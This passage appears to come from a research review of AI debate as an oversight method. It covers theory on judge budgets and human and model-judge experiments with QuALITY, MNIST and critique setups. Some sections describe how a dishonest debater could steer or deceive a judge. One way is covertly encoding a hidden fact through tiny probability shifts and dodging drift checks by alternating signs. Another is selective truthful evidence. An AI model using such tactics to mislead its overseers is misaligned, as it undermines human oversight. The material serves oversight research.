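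Splitting a question can also introduce a new error. An apparently clean way to split "What does the user want done?" is to ask one copy "What are the user's values?" and a second copy "Which action is best by those values?" If the first answer is only approximate, the second copy will search for the action that scores highest on a flawed description of those values, even though neither copy has done anything hostile.

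Debate reduces the burden on the judge because the debaters break the disagreement into smaller claims and the judge only has to follow them. Christiano played three informal rounds of a single-pixel picture debate, like the dispute over the dog and the cat, and thought that an honest debater could win quite easily, though three games are very little evidence. The method also needs differences that the debaters can put into words. People can often tell two similar faces apart without knowing which features they are using, and an honest debater in that position has no smaller claim to make.

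### Harm spread over many messages

When only the length of each message is capped, the total information a judge receives still grows with every message. Ten messages of 27 bits make 270 bits, which allows about 10^81 different conversations. A hostile speaker can build a misleading story from sentences that are each harmless, and testing each sentence separately would find nothing wrong.

A designer can rescue the counting argument by giving each message to a judge who has read none of the others. This is easy with software, because the designer can restore the same copy before each message, but human judging would require a new person each time. Anything one judge passes to the next must also fit within the budget, or the summaries can carry the story between judges. However, no judge then sees the whole debate, which brings back the problem of skills that work only on whole objects.

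The judge's other defence is the opponent, who can warn the judge before the story is complete. This works only if the debate has enough turns for the opponent to interrupt and the opponent gains by doing so.

### Steering the judge with the truth

The dangers described so far come from messages that corrupt or deceive. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows mathematically that a debater can also influence the judge while reporting almost exactly the truth and winning as often as an honest debater would. In its leading example, Alice correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. She also wants the judge to conclude that neglected maintenance caused the damage, though nobody has asked about the cause.

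The paper gives Alice a combined reward,

*U* = Φ + λΨ.

Φ is 1 if Alice wins and 0 if she loses, λ is how much she cares about her hidden aim, and Ψ measures her success at it. In the case the paper works out, Ψ is the number of bits that the judge's view of the debate reveals about a hidden yes/no fact *Q*. Alice may use any strategy that keeps her chance of winning above a set level.

The proofs use the 2023 protocol, in which Alice states a probability for each new bit of a long computation and Bob can challenge any figure. Here she estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if *Q* is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. For the least sensitive computations (*K* = 1), a Δ below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, changes her chance of winning against an honest Bob by at most about 1.3 points. The information revealed over *T* rounds is at least of order

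*h*·min(1, Δ²*T*),

where *h* is the initial uncertainty about *Q* in bits. The theorem assumes that every true probability lies between 1% and 99%. The paper's discussion gives the growth as Δ*T*, which would be far faster, but the proof supports only Δ²*T*.

In a simple case where every true probability is one half and Δ is just under 1/2,400, someone who counts the ones in the transcript could guess *Q* correctly about 53% of the time after 10,000 rounds, 80% after a million and 98% after six million. A turn limit therefore reduces this kind of signal, and a limit of 10,000 rounds removes almost all of it. But that limit also rules out any computation with more than 10,000 steps. The paper suggests shorter interactions as one possible remedy and leaves open how they would affect correctness and disclosure.

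A limit on precision helps in a different way. If Bob challenges a figure, the judge sees it, and its last digits can reveal *Q* at once. Suppose Alice bases each estimate on 1,000 samples, so an honest figure has three decimals, and Δ is 0.0003. Then 0.4123 can only be 0.412 plus Δ, and 0.4117 can only be 0.412 minus Δ. Rounding to three decimals turns both into 0.412. Alice could still round up slightly more often when *Q* is true, which restores the slow signal but not the instant one.

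The remedy that the paper does analyse requires more checking. Bob may also complain that Alice's figures have drifted in one direction over the last *W* rounds, and the judge then checks all of them. This catches a steady shift of 1/(150√*W*) or more when *K* = 1. With a window of 10,000 rounds, the limit is 1/15,000, about a sixth of the previous limit, and the signal becomes about 39 times weaker. However, settling one such complaint takes 30,000 times as many human answers as an ordinary challenge. The check also adds up errors with their signs, so if Alice alternated between adding and subtracting Δ in a pattern that the reader knew, the errors would cancel and the signal would survive. The theorem covers only steady shifts, and the paper does not claim to keep transcripts confidential.

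### Selection under a tight cap

These results concern tiny numerical shifts, and the paper contains no experiments. Choosing which facts to mention is a more familiar way to steer someone, and it takes very little space. In an example from the paper's appendix, a computer searches for any one of several valid answers. Every answer it could return is correct, but the location of the one it returns reveals how the answers are distributed.

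Suppose the bridge has 40 serious faults, and any one of them proves it unsafe. The judge thinks it equally likely that poor maintenance caused 30 and poor design caused 10, or the reverse. In fact, poor maintenance caused only 10. The rules require Alice to name a fixed number of faults. She names maintenance faults first, but the judge treats her list as a random sample.

| Faults Alice must name | Maintenance and design faults named | Judge's probability that most are from maintenance |
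|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 75% |
| 3 | 3 and 0 | 97% |
| 10 | 10 and 0 | over 99.99% |
| 20 | 10 and 10 | 50% |
| 21 or more | 10 and at least 11 | 0% |

Tightening the cap from ten faults to one makes the judge less confident in the false conclusion. Tightening it from 21 to ten makes things much worse, because Alice no longer has to mention the faults that would correct that conclusion. Even the smallest lists are misleading. Choosing three faults out of 40 takes only 14 bits, well inside the range Christiano considered probably safe. Testing every possible list in advance would not help, since each contains only true and relevant facts. A judge who knew Alice's aim could entirely discount a list of ten or fewer faults, but the judge does not know it.

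In feature debate, an opponent could use turns to reveal the facts the other side left out. A larger writing budget alone would not bring out the missing faults in the bridge debate. Alice can stop after naming ten of them if the rules allow it, and Bob, who is arguing that the bridge is safe, would hurt his own case by naming 30 more.

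## Experiments with human judges

Unlike Bob in the bridge debate, the debaters in most experiments with human judges have had a reason to bring up what their opponent leaves out. Many of these experiments used science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with long passages. Each question has a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters have read the story but the judge has not, and general knowledge helps little because the story is fiction.

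### When judges could skim the story

The earliest of these experiments found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had 14 freelance writers argue for assigned answers. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, plus one to three quotations of up to 250 characters. The two sides wrote independently, so neither responded to the other. A judge then had 90 seconds with both arguments, the quotations and the full story of about 5,000 words. At their longest, the arguments and quotations totaled about 400 words, roughly what most people can read in that time.

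The judges were 194 online workers. On about half of the questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and quotations, and 71.7% with the story, quotations and arguments. The order was the same on the remaining questions, so the quotations improved accuracy but adding the arguments did not. Judges also slightly favoured longer arguments. Every ten extra words in an argument made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, and the 500-character cap left writers little room to exploit this bias.

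*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that rebuttals made no difference either. Professional writers attacked the original arguments and could add more quotations. Sixteen judges, the more accurate half of a group of 32, had up to five minutes for each judgment, again with access to the story. With arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time before the rebuttals and 72.2% afterwards. With quotations alone, they were right 74.8% of the time at both stages. These figures count abstentions, about 7% of responses, as incorrect. A stronger incentive to abstain when unsure raised abstentions to 20–26%, but arguments still didn't help. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

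Judges in both experiments could ignore the debaters and search the story themselves. In a survey after the one-turn experiment, 21 of 91 people said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them.

### When judges saw only quotations

In the next experiment, judges could not open the story at all. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could quote at most 1.8% of an average story in one round. After each round, the judge could ask questions and decide whether to continue, but continuing slightly lowered the judge's score.

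The comparison condition was consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The adviser argued for the right answer half the time, and the judge didn't know when. Michael and colleagues doubled the adviser's limits to 1,500 characters and 500 characters of quotation, so that a full round contained as much text as in a debate.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
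| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Characters written per round | 1,319 | 1,004 |
| Share of the story quoted | 3.5% | 5.8% |

The difference in accuracy was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% of the length of consultancies, but this appears to be the ratio of rounds. Multiplying rounds by characters per round gives about 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy, so debates contained about 89% as much writing. They contained 61% as much quoted text from the story.

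Consultancy judges therefore saw more evidence but did worse. In 52% of their mistakes, they had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. The adviser could choose quotations selectively, as Alice did with the faults in the bridge. In a debate, an opponent can quote what the other side left out. A claim also becomes more believable if the opponent doesn't challenge it, even when no quotation supports it.

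Even good debates changed judges' probabilities less than the judges' accuracy suggests. Judges stated how likely they thought each answer was, and Michael and colleagues measured the average rise in the base-2 logarithm of the probability judges gave to the right answer. The average rise was 0.09 bits per round in debates and 0.01 in consultancies. Confident mistakes lower the average sharply. Starting from 50%, a judge who becomes 95% sure of the right answer gains 0.93 bits, while one who becomes 95% sure of the wrong answer loses 3.3.

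The results also depended on who was debating. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters under the same limits, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no significant difference. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates was repeated.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear benefit from debate between models. They used GPT-4-Turbo to generate 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds. Debaters had up to 150 words per argument and consultants had up to 300, and both kinds of transcript were limited to 900 words. In the main test, 21 trained people made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

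| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Question and answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The language models that judged these debates could not read the story either. When they could, their accuracy was about 92%. In 67% of the human judges' mistakes in debates, the debater with the right answer had used evidence poorly, often missing a quotation that would have settled the question. Letting that debater write more would have helped only if they had used the extra space to find better evidence.

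### How verified quotations save words

Both experiments used software to check quotations. Khan and colleagues used it to compare each quotation with the story and label only exact matches as verified, and they told judges to trust only verified quotations. Michael and colleagues built an interface that highlighted exact quotations in yellow.

Suppose Alice says that the captain sabotaged the ship. The judge has no reason to believe her, however much she writes. If she instead quotes a sentence in which the captain cuts a cable, and the software verifies the quote against the story, the judge knows that the story contains that sentence. The judge can know this without reading the story or using any of the checking budget.

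Verification also greatly limits what a debater can present as evidence. An average story in the 2023 experiment has fewer than seven million passages of up to 250 characters, so choosing one takes at most 23 bits. A debater who can write anything has about 10^75 plausible messages of 250 characters to choose from, by the rough estimate in the previous section. A quotation, like Bob's pointer to a bad gate, is a short reference to something the debater cannot change.

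A verified quotation can still mislead. Alice could quote a character who is lying, or stop just before a sentence that reverses the meaning. In a debate, Bob can respond by quoting the next few lines, but in a consultancy the judge has to think to ask for them.

Khan and colleagues tested the value of quotations with a language model as judge. Accuracy was highest when debaters could only quote, lower when they could quote and argue, and lowest when they could only argue. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the debater with the wrong answer more than the one with the right answer. People in the 2022 experiments also did slightly better with quotations alone. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments because people find them more natural to read. In a survey of 16 human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

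Some answers, such as one about the mood of a story, are hard to support with a quotation. This difficulty was a factor in 26% of the human judges' mistakes in debates. Verifying a quotation also shows only that the words appear in the source. That is enough to establish what a story's author wrote, but a sentence quoted accurately from a scientific paper can still be false.

### Debates with no text to quote

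More recent experiments have used factual claims that judges already have beliefs about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. They were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, whether they started with mainstream or sceptical views.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates without a hidden text or a quotation tool. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements on each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn, so a debate had at most 600 words. They collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. Each person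 chose a statement, read one debate or consultancy, and chose again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92) after debates (*p* = 0.028), but went from 51.3% (41 of 80) to 48.8% (39 of 80) after consultancies, a change that was not significant. The debate group started below 50%, so part of its improvement only brought it up to chance. If all 92 people had guessed at random, they would have given at least 53 right answers about 9% of the time. The nine-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy is also too small to be significant in groups of this size. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrected people's earlier answers than that it made them reliable judges.

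Language models read debates with the same limits, and their results varied widely. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models started with far more right answers than people did, which left them less room to improve and more room to get worse. Carro and colleagues also tested models instructed to hold a true or false general belief about the topic. In those tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. The difference between people and models in the paper's title therefore depends partly on the model and its starting beliefs.

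### Comparing the experiments

The table shows that much else changed along with the writing limits. The one-turn figures cover about half of that experiment's questions.

| Experiment | Limit for each debater | Access to the source | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 500 characters and up to three quotations | Full story, 90 seconds | 71.7% | 73.3%, quotations without arguments |
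| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | One argument and one rebuttal | Full story, 5 minutes per judgment | 72.2% | 74.8%, quotations without arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | 750 characters a turn, until the judge stops | Quotations only | 84% | 74%, consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | Three turns of 150 words | Quotations only | 88% | 78%, consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues | Three turns of 100 words | No source text | 57.6% | 48.8%, consultancy |

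The extra turn may not fully explain why debates with about three turns showed a benefit and those with one or two did not. Michael and colleagues, who ran the longer debates, also hid the story from judges and let them ask questions, and they suggest that both changes helped. Their debates averaged only 2.7 rounds, but the possibility of another round may have mattered even when nobody used it, because a debater who lied could never be sure that the opponent wouldn't get to reply.

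The comparison conditions changed too. In the 2022 experiments, arguments didn't help judges who already had quotations from both sides. The later experiments compared two opposed speakers with one who might be dishonest, and judges did better with two. These results are compatible. None of the later experiments tested human judges with a hidden story and quotations from both sides but no arguments, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from the arguments.

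Length alone is also a poor explanation for the gap between 88% and 57.6%. The 2024 debates had up to 900 words and the 2026 debates up to 600, but the 2024 judges also had verified quotations, training and practice from many debates. Most judges in 2026 read about an unfamiliar subject and saw only one debate.

### Changing one limit at a time

Fewer experiments have tested a limit directly, and the effects have been small. In a pilot for the one-turn experiment, giving judges 60, 90 or 120 seconds made almost no difference to those who saw arguments. The two-turn experiment tested an extra turn by adding rebuttals, but only for judges who could also consult the story.

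Khan and colleagues tested argument length with human judges who could not see the story being debated. Arguments were either 80 to 110 words long or 300 to 350. Across all their experiments of this kind with GPT-4 models, judges' accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92%, which suggests that tripling the length made little difference. But the length test included only 32 questions and 578 judgments. If the judgments were split evenly between the two lengths and between debate and consultancy, the test could reliably detect a difference of about ten percentage points, but not one of five.

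Very short limits may still do harm. Michael and colleagues chose a limit of 750 characters after running pilots. Debaters sometimes couldn't make a coherent case in less space, and they often didn't use the extra space when given more. The researchers did not measure how the different limits affected accuracy.

More turns gave no clear benefit when the judges were language models. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found the highest accuracy after one or two. Strong judges' accuracy stayed about the same in longer debates, but GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found language model judges equally accurate with and without a second turn. Khan and colleagues still used three rounds, so that debaters could criticise each other in the second and defend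 themselves in the third.

Judges can lose accuracy by stopping too soon. Of the roughly 24 debates that judges got wrong in the 2023 experiment, about six ended after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Two more ended as soon as the judge switched sides. The scoring penalty for another round was small enough that a judge who was 90% confident would gain from one that raised this to 92%, but the scoring ignored the time and effort of reading it. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the opening statements and after any change of mind.

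In the 2024 experiment, judges who only read the finished debate were as accurate as judges who could ask questions. This suggests that a judge's comments are not essential when the debaters already know what is in dispute, although judges in the 2023 pilots found debates more confusing without their questions.

Adding judges may be a better use of human time than lengthening debates. Khan and colleagues raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98% by combining up to six judgments on the same question and giving more weight to confident ones. Six people reading 900 words each read 5,400 words in total. Some of the gain may have come from differences between the debates they read. In the 2026 experiment, majority votes by small groups were right 62.5% of the time after the debate. Discussion among the judges did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2%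 afterwards.

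## Experiments with machine judges

People are too slow and expensive to judge the same debates repeatedly under different limits. A fixed model can, so experimenters can change one limit while keeping the questions, debaters and judge the same.

### Four pixels or six

In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues tested debate with a machine judge on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each an image of 784 pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw none of it at first. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits fit those pixels better.

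Irving and colleagues trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels and then left it unchanged. The debaters tried 10,000 continuations before each move to approximate the best play against that judge. The table compares the judge's accuracy on random pixels with how often the honest debater won.

| Pixels | Random pixels | Debate, liar can switch digits | Debate, liar must name one digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
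| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the liar plays one game for each of the nine wrong digits, and the honest debater has to win all nine.

The pixel experiment is the cleanest test of a tiny budget because the judge learns only the pixels and the two digits the debaters name. Style of argument can't sway the judge, and the debaters can't misreport a pixel. A pixel's position and brightness carry at most about 18 bits, so six pixels carry at most 106 bits and four about 70. Cutting the number of pixels from six to four lowered the judge's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points when the pixels were random, but by only 3.7 when committed debaters chose them. Accuracy was almost 26 points higher with four debated pixels than with six random ones.

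Much of the benefit comes from making the liar commit to a digit. Naming one of nine wrong digits takes just over three bits, but in the four-pixel game it raises the honest debater's win rate by 25.5 percentage points. The honest debater then only has to reveal pixels that rule out that digit. Commitment also removes most of the advantage of moving last, which Kovařík and Carey treat as a warning sign. With four pixels, the honest debater gains 17.4 points from moving second if the liar can switch digits, but only 2.9 if the liar can't.

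Most of the lies that still worked involved an 8 or a 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. An honest debater could have refuted a false 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would be white, but the rules let debaters show only non-black pixels. Some of the remaining error probably comes from this rule and not from the size of the budget. The experiment also can't separate the effect of a reading budget from that of a turn limit, since every extra pixel took an extra turn.

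Irving and colleagues also played the single-pixel debate informally with people, arguing over whether an image showed a cat or a dog, and found it extremely difficult to lie. If Alice says a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can win by revealing that pixel, so he concedes the point if he reveals nothing.

### One adviser or two debaters

The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels. A single adviser might have picked equally useful pixels. A later version of the experiment, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, compares debate with a single adviser. It divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four. In consultancy, an adviser names an answer and picks all four cells. In debate, the adviser picks two and an opponent picks the other two.

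Debate did better than consultancy when the judge was trained on random cells and then left unchanged, as in 2018. With a full-strength adviser, the adviser's answer was right more often in debate on all six sets of images, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points. Although there are only 58,905 ways to choose four cells from 36, a strong adviser could still find a choice that made the judge confident in a wrong answer. Having an opponent mostly protected the judge from this.

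However, a simpler method worked nearly as well. The adviser names the answer that the judge finds most likely on average across all possible choices of cells, so nobody needs to select evidence. Debate never beat this method by more than 2.9 points. The method works because random parts of these images usually point to the right answer, whereas random lines from a book would rarely help answer a question about its plot.

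Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when the judge could learn how debaters choose cells. The experimenters trained each judge on the selections its own protocol produced and told it which answer the adviser had named. The table shows these judges' accuracy on digits and on clothing pictures that had been altered to defeat simple methods. The ranges cover three scoring rules.

| How the four cells are chosen | Digits | Clothing |
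|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Debate in two turns | 93.3–94.1% | 75.3–76.1% |
| Debate in four turns | 88.3–88.9% | 65.5–67.5% |

Comparing the last two rows nearly isolates the effect of a turn limit, since in both the judge sees four cells and each debater picks two. Taking four turns instead of two lowered accuracy by about five points on digits and nine on clothing. The experimenters found no clear explanation. The debaters may have played worse with four turns because each game was limited to 1,296 evaluations to keep the computing equal. That limit let them compare 36 pairs of cells per turn in a two-turn debate, but only six cells per turn in a four-turn debate.

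The same project also let debaters attach one extra bit to each cell they revealed. The bit had no fixed meaning, but the judge could learn to interpret it. Accuracy hardly changed. The debaters seem to have used the bits mostly to repeat the answer that the adviser had already named.

These results limit what the 2018 figures can show. A few well-chosen pixels can be enough for a good verdict, but an opponent may help only if the judge treats selected evidence as random. Both experiments used small networks, and the later project leaves open whether more capable judges could make better use of a debate.

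### More turns in text debates

Language models can make arguments as well as reveal evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using nine tasks with 128 questions each. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. All these models are now well behind the best available.

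In three tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, everyone had the same information, so the debaters' only advantage was skill. The ninth task used questions with images that everyone could see. The debates largely followed the format of Khan and colleagues, with a fixed number of rounds.

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. When the article was hidden, they also did better with debate than alone, though not as well as when they could read the article. On the other tasks, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is a weak comparison because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. When they let the adviser choose a side, judges found it equally convincing whether its choice was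 right or wrong. Judges were much better at spotting a wrong choice in debates where one side could choose its answer.

Changing the number of turns had little effect. This is weak evidence for any single task, because an accuracy of 75% on 128 questions has a standard error of almost four points, which could easily hide a modest benefit from extra turns. Across all nine tasks, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points, so a large effect on the overall average would probably have been detected.

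### One critique instead of a debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, goes further and removes the exchange of replies. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and agrees or disagrees with it. In the full debate, both then give two rounds of speeches, writing at the same time in each round. A weaker model, which sees the full problem and solution, then judges whether the solution is right.

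The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) then added mathematics and compared four amounts of text: the solution alone, the solution with the proposer's later explanations (consultancy), the solution with one critique, and the full debate.

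The experiments scored judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for favouring one verdict. The F1 score for each verdict combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how often it gives that verdict when it should. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 37.8%. In the table, the stronger model comes first in each pair, and scores are percentages.

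| Task and models | Solution alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
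| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Adding the speeches to the critique changed the score by −5.0 to +1.9 points, or about −0.5 on average. In the first three rows, where debate helped most, a single critique raised the score by 14 to 18.5 points over the solution alone, and adding the speeches left the judge's verdict unchanged in 94–99% of cases.

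One reply may be enough for these problems because the judge can check the critic's objection directly. The critic can name an input on which a program fails, or an example grid that breaks the proposed rule, which leaves the proposer little to say. A dispute with a longer chain of objections and replies, like the one over the passport, would be a better test of whether extra turns matter.

A second adviser was no substitute for a critic. In programming, the stronger Qwen pair scored 2.1 points higher with two independent advisers, each defending their own solution, than with one, but the difference was not significant. The weaker pair scored 5.6 points lower with two. In mathematics, all three judges scored 6.8 to 10.6 points lower with one adviser's explanations than with the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts and found that the explanations led judges to agree with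 wrong solutions.

Elasky and colleagues count the gpt-oss models in mathematics among the pairs that debate helped, because the judge scored 74.6 with debate, well above the 68.2 with consultancy. But the judge scored 75.0 with the solution alone, so debate only avoided the harm the explanations had done.

### When a critique helps

The May paper proposes that a critique helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In code and puzzles, both conditions held for the three pairs that benefited and neither held for the other two. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than the unaided judge, and the critic in the weaker Qwen pair was only 0.7 points better.

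When their verdicts were correct, the three judges that benefited had worked through the problem themselves at least 78% of the time. The weak gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one, because it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

The rule comes from only five pairs, and stronger models also tended to meet both conditions. One further test kept the transcripts the same but used the 122B model itself as the judge for the stronger Qwen pair. Debate's lead over consultancy in programming fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the score with consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5 while the score with debate stayed at about 84. Giving the original judge simpler instructions also cut the lead, to 7.3 points, again by improving the score with consultancy. Similarly, Carro and colleagues found that judges who started out less confident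 gained more from debate.

Even where a critique helps, the judge may be mostly copying the critic. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's score with a critique was within three points of the critic's own. For the stronger Qwen pair in programming, the judge's recall, the share of cases it labels correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop is expected, since critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect the judge largely accepts the critic's verdict without checking it, in which case one critique is enough only if the critic is trustworthy.

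The critic in these experiments had no incentive to be dishonest, because it could agree with the proposer and was not rewarded for winning. A commenter on the June post objected that this was a way of organising a grader rather than an adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that the format was not adversarial and said they wanted to test competitive versions too. A dishonest critic could raise a false objection that the proposer would need a rebuttal to answer, so the finding that rebuttals add nothing may not hold when the critic is dishonest.

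The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours debate because judges in consultancy approve more solutions. In reply, Elasky and colleagues reported ordinary accuracy. Debate still beat consultancy by 10.8 and 10.9 points for the two pairs on puzzles and by 7.6 points for the stronger Qwen pair in programming. In mathematics, debate's lead with the same Qwen pair shrank from 15.5 points on macro-F1 to 2.5 on accuracy.

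### Letting the judge check a few claims

In April 2026, a single researcher tested limits on how many claims a judge could check and found that allowing a few checks made judges worse. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three imaginary continents and 106 questions about them, each of which required combining several facts. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the descriptions and debated each question, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, with three statements each. The judge could not read the descriptions, but could ask another copy of Llama, acting as an oracle, whether the text supported particular claims.

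The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each budget from zero to five checks had 318 debates, three per question. The last column covers only 39 debates.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

For the larger judge, the dishonest debater won six debates with no checks and about 30 with two, a difference too large to attribute to chance. For the smaller judge, only the rise from 18.6% to 26.1% is clearly too large to attribute to chance, and that assumes debates on the same question are independent. The smaller judge could not use a large number of checks because the questions and answers did not fit in its context window.

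The researcher read the debates that judges had decided correctly without checks but wrongly with them, and found two main causes. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge asked about a true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle wrongly rejected it. In one example, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not a dispute. The oracle should have answered that the text did not address this, but it answered no.

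The smaller judge more often made a mistake of its own. In about 80% of its cases, it checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and, when the oracle confirmed the statement, concluded that the dishonest debater was right overall. A more accurate oracle would not fix this, because the oracle's answer was already correct.

Neither problem arises in the proofs in earlier sections, where checks are usually reliable and the rules define what each result means. In cross-examination, the opponent also picks the claim to check, and the debate ends if that claim is false. Here the judge had to pick one claim that was both disputed and decisive from the many in six statements. A single check can be enough if an opponent knows which claim to check, but it may do harm if the judge uses it on whatever looks easy to verify.

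The evidence that more checks remove the harm is weak. If the dishonest debater's true chance of winning were still 5.3%, as with five checks, it would lose all 39 debates about 12% of the time. The results also come from one set of models and three invented worlds, and much of the harm to the larger judge came from a faulty oracle. The larger judge was right 98% of the time with no checks, so the wrong answers may have been too easy to reject. Checks could help more in debates where the arguments alone leave the judge unsure.

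### Limits varied and limits left fixed

These experiments tested some limits much more thoroughly than others:

| Experiment | What varied | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2018 | Pixels seen (4 or 6), and turns with them | One pixel per turn |
| Image cells | Turns (2 or 4); one extra bit per cell | Four cells seen |
| Kenton and colleagues | Number of turns | Access to the article |
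| Proposer and critic | Speeches after the critique (two rounds or none) | Length limit for each speech |
| Imaginary continents | Checks (0 to 20) | Three statements per debater |

The main gap in the experiments with language models as judges is that they varied the number of speeches but not the length of each one. Removing a speech takes away both words and a chance to reply, so the results cannot show whether ten short messages are better than two long ones.

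These experiments also used set formats, which limit how a debater can evade an objection. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies debate without a set format. The OpenAI team had trouble with this kind of debate in 2019, when the debaters were human.

The language models in these experiments had also not been trained to win debates under the limits they faced, whereas the pixel debaters searched for the best moves against their particular judge. When the judge stayed the same, stronger play made a lone adviser's answers less accurate but left accuracy in debate about the same. A limit that makes little difference to a language model without this training could matter much more to one that has learned to exploit it.

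## Training runs with capped critiques

Training reinforces whatever wins, so a small bias in the judge can have a large effect on a trained debater's arguments. In the one-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, the human judges slightly favoured longer arguments, but the writers had little room to exploit this and weren't learning from thousands of verdicts. A model trained by reinforcement learning (RL) generates many versions of an argument, and each update makes the highest-reward versions more likely. If longer arguments win slightly more often, the arguments grow until extra length no longer increases the reward.

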